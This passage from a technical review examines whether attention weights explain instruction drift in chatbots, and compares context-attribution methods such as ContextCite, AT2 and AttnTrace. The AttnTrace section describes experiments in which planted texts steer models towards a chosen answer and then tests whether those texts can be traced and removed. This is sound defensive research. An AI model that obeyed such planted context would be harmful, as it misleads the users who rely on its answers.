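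Here α_{t,i} is the weight a head gives to token i when the text is t tokens long. The share π(t) stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention were spread evenly over the text, a 50-token prompt would receive 10% of it when the text was 500 tokens long and 2.5% at 2,000 tokens, and the share would shrink with every new token. The growing length of the text therefore does not explain the steps in the plot.

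The measurement is quite narrow. The plot covers 12 conversations and shows one of the hundreds of attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The drift scores come from a different model, the 70-billion-parameter chat version. Further training on human feedback raised the smaller model's share of attention, but the share still declined. Some of this falling share could also be weight on an attention sink.

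Li and colleagues also propose a geometric explanation. In a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks, the vectors of the tokens the model generates stay close to the range of directions in the system prompt, so the prompt keeps its share of the total range. Text from the other speaker adds new directions, which reduces that share. This fits the steps, but the theory compares ranges of directions and doesn't calculate attention weights.

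The plot shows what the paper calls "merely the co-occurrence of instruction drift and attention decay". To test whether one contributes to the other, the researchers changed the attention weights.

### Turning the attention back up

Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.36 becomes 0.60 and a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. The proportions among the prompt's tokens and among the other tokens stay the same. They tested it with 20 pairs of system prompts, applying it to every attention operation in the 70-billion-parameter chat model whose drift they had measured.

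With split-softmax, the model followed its instructions better but did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The stronger the intervention, the larger the loss. The paper therefore compared split-softmax with two other methods at the same loss of MMLU accuracy. The first repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The second, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as either of them.

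This is good evidence that the weight on a system prompt can affect whether the model follows it. As in the 2019 experiments, the trained model didn't produce the edited weights itself, but here its behaviour changed in the predicted direction. The evidence that *falling* attention causes drift is weaker, because extra attention might make up for drift that has some other cause.

The timing of the effect also fits the attention explanation poorly. Split-softmax raises small shares of attention proportionally more than large ones (fivefold from 0.04, but less than twofold from 0.36), so if lost attention were the whole problem, the method should be particularly useful late in a conversation. But it did better than repeating the prompt in the early rounds and worse in the later ones. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because repetition has the advantage of placing a fresh copy of the prompt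 close to the latest message.

A more direct test would restore the prompt's share in round eight to its round-one level and see whether the model's score recovers fully. An equally informative test would lower the share in round one to its round-eight level. If the model then ignored its instructions straight away, that would be strong evidence that attention decay can cause drift. Li and colleagues trace drift to a mismatch between training on continuous text or single replies and use in long conversations. If so, falling attention would be one step in the process rather than its origin.

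### Giving more attention to small words

Dangal and Shakya also raised attention, but to function words (articles and common prepositions) and punctuation. They proposed that these tokens might relay information across a sentence. They used encyclopaedia passages of up to 512 tokens, with no conversations or instructions, and added a fixed number, at most 2, to the raw score of every function token in every head.

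They report that this raised average attention on function tokens by 16% to 24%. This is a relative increase in a very small weight, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B, not a share of all attention. They checked for the increase only in tokens five places back, although most of the distances they tested were longer.

| Model | Parameters | Training-free runs (random seeds) | Effect of the extra attention |
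|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 5 | 1.6 points better on average at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without driving it, but there are reasons to be cautious. Adding 2 to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before the softmax normalizes the weights. In a single head, the net increase could be as small as 16% to 24% only if function tokens already held about 80% of the attention. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 also equals its average for *all* tokens five places back, so the check may not have isolated the function tokens. The effects in the table are in points of "degradation", which the paper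 defines as the fall in attention with distance, so it's unclear how far they measure the models' predictions, if at all.

A separate experiment did test behaviour. The models read four facts about people with invented names, and the researchers checked whether the models then ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

| Model | Fall in attention between 5 and 80 tokens back | Right name ranked highest, with the fact 80 tokens back |
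|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |

Among the three models, the one whose attention falls least does best and the one whose attention falls most does worst. This is what attention would predict, though Dangal and Shakya describe the gap between OPT and Llama as the opposite. Three models of different sizes and designs can't establish a link either way. Better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's view is that OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% to 84.0% as the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, while its attention to the fact fell. But as they point out, moving the fact also changed the spacing between it and the others.

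An attention head multiplies each word's vector by the attention weight that word receives, so a function word's effect on a later prediction depends on both. Some researchers argue that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, and not because of the attention they receive. In GPT-2, for instance, inserting commas between content words lowered the probability of a later word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random words. But apart from the small effect of shifting the other words along, a comma can affect that probability only if some head gives its vector weight.

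That product also explains how the results of both interventions could be right. Extra weight on "Always reply in French" adds more of a vector relevant to the reply, while extra weight on "of" may add little that is useful. The experiment on function words therefore doesn't refute the one on system prompts, which used a much larger model and moved attention to the instruction's text.

### Attention as a figure of speech

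Outsiders can't read the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-4.1, so people often infer attention from what the models write, such as their citations. In one setup, a user supplies new documents in each of eight turns and asks each time for an updated summary with citations. Across a range of language models from 2024 and 2025, the second summary cites documents from the first and second turns about equally (48% and 49% of citations). In the eighth summary, 20% of citations are to documents from turn 8, compared with apparently 8% each for turns 2 and 3.

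The models cite documents from the latest turn more than those from earlier turns. If each turn supplied the same number of documents, an even split would be 12.5% per turn, so the imbalance is considerable. Here, "attention" means something like "being mentioned". Citations have an advantage over attention weights because they are part of the output. But a model could put a lot of weight on a document and still leave it out of the summary, or copy a citation from its previous summary without drawing on the document again. A removal test would be needed to show how much the summary relies on each document.

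In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the word "attention" even more loosely. They blame poor performance in long conversations on attention "pollution" by earlier errors, "dilution" by wordy replies, and "drift" away from standing instructions. They also wrongly say that standard attention gives every token equal weight, when the softmax exists to give tokens different weights. They don't measure any model's attention weights. Their evidence is GPT-4's ratings, automatic checks of whether replies follow an instruction, and exact-match scores on tasks. Their "attention score" is the similarity between compressed versions of the new message and an old reply.

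Their system still works well. It keeps standing instructions at the front of the input, compresses old replies and leaves out turns that seem unrelated to the new message. In conversations averaging more than 60 turns, this raised the rating of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. The most informative result comes from removing old replies. Instruction following scored 6.63 when the system kept every old reply in full, 7.89 when it discarded them all and 8.18 when it chose selectively. Old replies can evidently make the model perform worse, as in the maths conversations where deleting them raised success rates. These scores don't show whether the harm comes through attention weights or through misleading content that the model would use at any weight.

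Another of their results has a simpler explanation than attention. Without the part that stores instructions, the system's score fell to 1.95. The system selects old turns by similarity, and "start all responses with O" has little in common with a question about sport, so the instruction probably never reached the model.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped the claim about equal weights when they rewrote *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*. Their "working hypothesis" is now that the way the input is put together contributes to the problem, and they define drift as standing instructions losing influence when the topic changes. This definition is an improvement because one can test an instruction's influence by removing it, without looking at any weights. The paper still uses "attention" in its title and in the names of all three problems.

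One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. The user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. In the fourth turn, the user asks for a fundraising email, and both the ordinary model and the improved system begin with "Subject". The improved system's input at that point had the instruction near the top and no earlier conversation between it and the request, so a long history can't have diluted the instruction. The usual format of an email is a more likely cause. By the tenth turn, the improved system was following the instruction again ("Revel in the joy…"), but the ordinary model, whose input had grown to about 2,369 tokens, was not.

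### Whether drift keeps growing

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift levelled off during a conversation. It did not get worse with every turn, as would be expected if a longer history steadily weakened the system prompt. They measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. This is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and a Qwen 2 model, which played customers in simulated service conversations. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from the early turns to the late ones.

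In a second task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style. Dongre and colleagues fitted the change in divergence D from one turn to the next with a straight line:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b D_t

A negative b means that high values tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at a level of −a/b. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives a level of 14.8. The paper interprets the negative b as a force that pulls the model back. But b would also be about −1 if there were no such force and the divergence at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average. The task had eight turns, so each line appears to be fitted to only seven changes. The results give stronger support for the claim that drift didn't accumulate in these conversations than for any explanation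 of why it didn't.

Restating the user's goal usually helped. In the service conversations, two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the ratings given by another model from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the decline in Llama 2's scores over eight rounds. A small model's probabilities differ from GPT-4.1's even in the first turn, for reasons unrelated to forgetting, and this steady gap could hide a gradual loss of one instruction. Llama 2's drift scores directly measured how well it followed the instruction. Measuring both that score and attention to the system prompt in the same model, over a much longer conversation, would help to separate the two. If attention kept falling after the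 score levelled off, the share of attention alone could not explain how well the model followed its instructions.

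## Methods that turn attention into a tested measure of influence

One way to find out which of a large language model's attention weights matter is to remove parts of the input, measure how the output changes, and check which weights predict those changes. This is a form of context attribution, which means scoring the parts of a model's input by their influence on a particular output.

### Fitting scores to random removals

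Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, leave attention out of their method altogether. ContextCite deletes a random selection of sentences from the input, keeping each with a probability of one half, and records how probable the model's original answer still is. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits a straight-line formula to the results:

log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

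Here f is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed, b is a constant, and the coefficient wᵢ is the influence score of sentence i. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which suits a linear model better than a probability does because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1.

Fitting 98 coefficients would normally take at least 98 runs. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite used 32 runs for 98 sentences, because its fitting procedure, the lasso, sets a coefficient to zero unless a nonzero value improves the fit enough. This works when an answer depends on only a few sentences, which the researchers found was often the case. In the Antarctica example, two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

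The scores are predictions, so one can check them on removals not used in the fitting. One check deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the answer's log-probability drops. Another makes new random deletions and calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) report correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite on three datasets and three models. They point out that this check favours ContextCite because it closely resembles the task used to fit ContextCite's scores.

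Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues also tried a plain attention score, which averages the weights over all heads and layers and adds them up for each sentence. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so anyone using it on a new model would need removal tests to find out whether it works there.

Random removal measures the influence of repeated information better than single deletions do, but it still underestimates that influence when many turns repeat the same information. Suppose any one of several turns is enough to add 4 to the log-odds of the reply, and each turn is removed half the time. With two such turns, a linear fit gives each a score of 2, which adds up to the full 4. With five, a turn makes a difference only when the other four are missing, so each gets 4 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.25, for a total of 1.25.

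Trinh and colleagues measured how much a set of passages improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The passage ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of that improvement on its own, but removing it from the full set lost only 7%, presumably because the other passages supplied much of the same information.

### Learning which heads to trust

ContextCite has to start again for every answer, with at least 32 runs of the model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked whether the attention weights from a single run could predict the same removal effects. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text i as

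score(i) = Σₕ θₕ aᵢₕ

where aᵢₕ is the total weight that head h puts on the text, averaged over the words of the answer, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. The coefficients are the same for every input. If a head's attention tends to go to text whose removal changes the answer, its coefficient will be large, and if its attention has nothing to do with such effects, the coefficient will be close to zero.

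Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 runs, with 32 random removals in each of 2,000 examples. Each removal set all attention to the chosen text to zero in every head and layer, but left the text itself in place. This is the transformer's version of setting a slot's weight to zero in every hop, and it cuts off every route by which the text could reach the answer.

AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate formula to many removals for each answer, and better than the plain average or gradients, even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which the plain average again did badly. It worked nearly as well when the 2,000 training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task at hand. Training takes 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. Compared with a method that needs 32 runs per answer, AT2 takes less computation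 overall after about 2,000 answers. A company that wants to explain every reply would soon reach that number, but a researcher with one puzzling conversation would do better to run the removals directly.

The same idea could settle how to combine the three columns of the booking bot's heatmap, for which there is no agreed method. One could fit three coefficients, one per hop, to the effects of deleting turns. If the third were much larger than the others, there would be some justification for looking only at the last column.

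However, a coefficient reflects what a head's attention usually means over thousands of examples, and a particular turn may be an exception. AT2 doesn't use value vectors, so it can't detect when a head that normally attends to support for the answer has instead attended to a turn that counts against it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a related problem, which also applies to the Paris heatmap. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the same attention weights contribute to both predictions, whichever word it goes on to write. The researchers also note that attention weights leave out the effects of texts on each other.

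#### When a trained score finds relevance instead

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) adapted AT2 to models that choose from a list of possible answers without writing text, much as the booking bot does. They trained their coefficients on the effect of removing one sentence or table row at a time. On models built from Google's Gemma, computing the scores adds 2% to 7% to the model's answer time, and the method is 68 to 88 times faster than ContextCite with 128 removals.

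On 3,279 questions about documents in which people had marked the evidence, Jevidence ranked a marked passage first more often than the removal test did for 20 of 24 models. Jevidence had learned only from removal effects, which measure what the model relied on. The questions tested whether it found what people considered relevant, so the result doesn't show that it measures reliance better than the removal test does.

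Cheng and colleagues say they want evidence for the right answer, whatever the model did. Jevidence suits that purpose because it often finds the marked passage even when the model answers wrongly, and its ranking hardly changes when the question contains a wrong suggestion. These results are more worrying for a developer who wants to know why the model answered wrongly, because if using the wrong sentence caused the error, a good explanation would identify that sentence.

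### Why the plain average fails

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a plain average of attention weights is a poor guide to influence. This average covers the weights from each word of the answer to each word of a text, in every head and layer.

AttnTrace averages only the five largest attention weights in each text. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, which act as small attention sinks. Its developers suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather information about the sentence and that the other weights are mostly noise, so averaging every weight would hide the useful ones. In a conversation, using only the top five would stop a long, chatty turn from hiding the three words that state the party size.

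Attention also spreads out when several texts support the same answer. To counter this, AttnTrace draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the texts, recomputes the weights for each sample, and averages the results. Wang and colleagues support this with a proof that the largest possible weight on a set of important tokens falls as the set grows and its members become more alike.

That explains why the weights shrink but not why the ranking suffers. In a single head with fixed raw scores, deleting some texts raises all the other weights by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The benefit of deleting texts must therefore come from combining heads or from changes in the vectors. For example, suppose one head divides its attention equally among five texts that say the same thing, and another always puts half its weight on an irrelevant text and half on the question. Averaged over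 the two heads, each of the five gets 0.10 and the irrelevant text gets 0.25. In a sample that contains only one of the five, that text gets 0.50 and the irrelevant one still gets 0.25.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by planting five texts in each input. These texts pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a particular answer, so the researchers knew which texts had caused it. The table shows what share of each method's five top-ranked texts were planted, and how long each method took per answer.

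| Material | Plain average | AT2 | Removing one text at a time | ContextCite | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Long stories (NarrativeQA) | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Meeting transcripts (QMSum) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Encyclopaedia questions (NQ) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
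| Questions over several documents (HotpotQA) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Web search questions (MS-MARCO) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Seconds per answer | 0.7–3.3 | 1.1–4.0 | 19–464 | 102–648 | 6–44 |

The plain average does better here than its reputation suggests, and it beats AT2 on the last three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that which heads matter depends on the task, so coefficients learned on one kind of text may not suit another. In AT2's own tests, however, general training data worked well. Removing one text at a time does worst because the model can still get the same answer from the other four, so these figures don't show that attention is in general a better measure of reliance than removal.

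AttnTrace doesn't test whether removing a text changes the answer, so its scores need a separate removal test. In an experiment with three planted texts per question, Llama gave the planted answer 77% of the time. Deleting the five texts that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced this to 1%. For GPT-5, a closed model, the researchers ran Llama over GPT-5's answers and used Llama's attention to choose which texts to delete. This reduced GPT-5's planted answers from 60% to none. One model's attention can evidently locate what influenced another when the influence is this strong. Ordinary conversation turns have subtler effects, and two models could easily differ in which turns they use.

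### Influence that passes through the model's own replies

All of these methods measure the input's direct effect on the answer. But a language model also reads what it has written so far, so a fact in the input can affect the end of an answer through its effect on the middle. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, observe that many attribution methods compute these indirect effects and then discard them, keeping only the direct link from the prompt to each word.

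Their alternative, CAGE, keeps the whole network of links. It takes any existing method for scoring earlier words, replaces negative scores with zero, and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated word sum to 1. These shares form a table A, with one row for each word and one column for each word that could have influenced it. The total influence is then

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

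where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate word, and so on.

In a conversation, the intermediate words include the model's past replies. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy, and the chatbot promises to leave out nuts. Later the user asks for a dessert, and the chatbot suggests lemon sorbet. Say the suggestion draws 0.6 of its influence from the chatbot's promise, 0.3 from the request for dessert and 0.1 directly from the allergy turn. The promise itself drew 0.9 from the allergy turn and 0.1 from the system prompt. The allergy turn's total share is then

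0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

compared with 0.30 for the request. A method that discards the chatbot's own words would see only 0.1 and 0.3, and would make the request look three times as important as the allergy.

A removal test must also distinguish direct from total effects. Deleting the allergy turn while leaving the promise in the history tests only the direct effect, and the chatbot would probably still avoid nuts. Testing the total effect also requires regenerating the model's earlier reply without the allergy turn. The choice is similar to whether to freeze or recompute the later hops of a memory network.

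Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with five direct methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using three datasets that require several steps of reasoning. They checked whether each method covered the parts of the prompt known to be necessary, and how faithful its scores were. They report average improvements of up to 40% over the direct methods and a maximum of 134%. These improvements are relative, so a large one may partly reflect a low score for the direct method.

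The method's simplifications would matter in a chat. Negative scores become zero, so a turn that made the reply less likely gets no share of the influence. The shares must also sum to 1, so all the influence is assigned to the prompt, even for something the model made up. If a chatbot invents a restaurant's closing time and repeats it three turns later, the totals will attribute the mistake to the user's messages. A developer would have to look at the intermediate links to see that it started in the chatbot's own reply. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a structured abstraction and don't claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation.

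### Turns that tell the model what it already knows

A language model has a great deal of knowledge from training before any conversation starts. Trinh and colleagues tested how this affects attribution by training three models on selected texts about computer security. They then gave each model multiple-choice questions with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts it hadn't been trained on, and applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite.

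If a method's ranking of the passages depended only on what they contribute to the right answer, it should change little after the extra training. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3, so the lowest scores are barely above chance. Some of the change could come from retraining itself, and a model trained on unrelated texts would be a useful control.

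Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages a model had been given in extra training. The best result was 52% correct, and guessing would give 50%. None of the four methods was built for this, and the researchers had to add a rule that turns scores into labels. The labels also cover only the extra training, and the models may have learned some of the other passages' contents before it. Still, a developer can't assume from a low score that the model already had the information.

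Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what they are meant to measure. The contribution of a passage's text is different from the contribution of the knowledge it contains. If the scores are meant to measure reliance on the passage, a lower score after training is correct, because the model no longer needs the passage. The low score does not show that the passage is irrelevant or that the model ignored it.

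Suppose a user writes "France uses the euro" and then asks how much cash to bring to Paris. The model suggests 200 euros. Deleting the first message would barely change this answer, because the model would have used euros anyway. ContextCite would therefore give the message a score near zero, even though it supports the answer and the model may have attended closely to it. Changing "euro" to "franc" would reveal more, since a model that took the message into account would probably at least comment on it. A message such as "we will be six" is easier to interpret. The model can't learn the size of this user's party from training, so deleting every mention of it should change the booking.

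Attention-based scores can fail here in the opposite direction. A head may attend to the message about the euro even when the model's answer doesn't depend on it, and AT2 would then assign the message an influence that doesn't show up in a removal test. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, because part of Jevidence's lead over removal in finding marked evidence comes from questions that the model answers without relying on the document.

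### Tested on documents, not yet on turns

The main experiments with these methods use documents, not multi-turn dialogue. ContextCite is tested on encyclopaedia articles, news stories and sets of passages. AT2 is also tested on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and CAGE on reasoning that follows a single prompt. Jevidence answers questions about documents. Trinh and colleagues list dialogue history as one kind of context but test only on written passages.

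AttnTrace comes closest to a test on conversation, using meeting transcripts that average about 10,600 words. All but one of the methods in the table did well on them. But the researchers cut the transcripts into 100-word blocks, regardless of speaker, and looked for planted instructions. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the method could find the remark that led to a particular reply.

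Turns also depend on each other more than the sentences of an article do. If random deletion removes "Would you like the early or the late train?" and keeps "The late one", the model receives an answer without its question. ContextCite would do this often, since it drops about half of the pieces in every run. Deleting each question together with its answer would avoid the worst cases, but it wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

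The obvious next step for AT2 is to learn the coefficients from conversations and test them on much longer ones. A head that reliably attends to the relevant turn among five may not do so among fifty, and the 64,000 training runs would be wasted if the coefficients had to change with conversation length.
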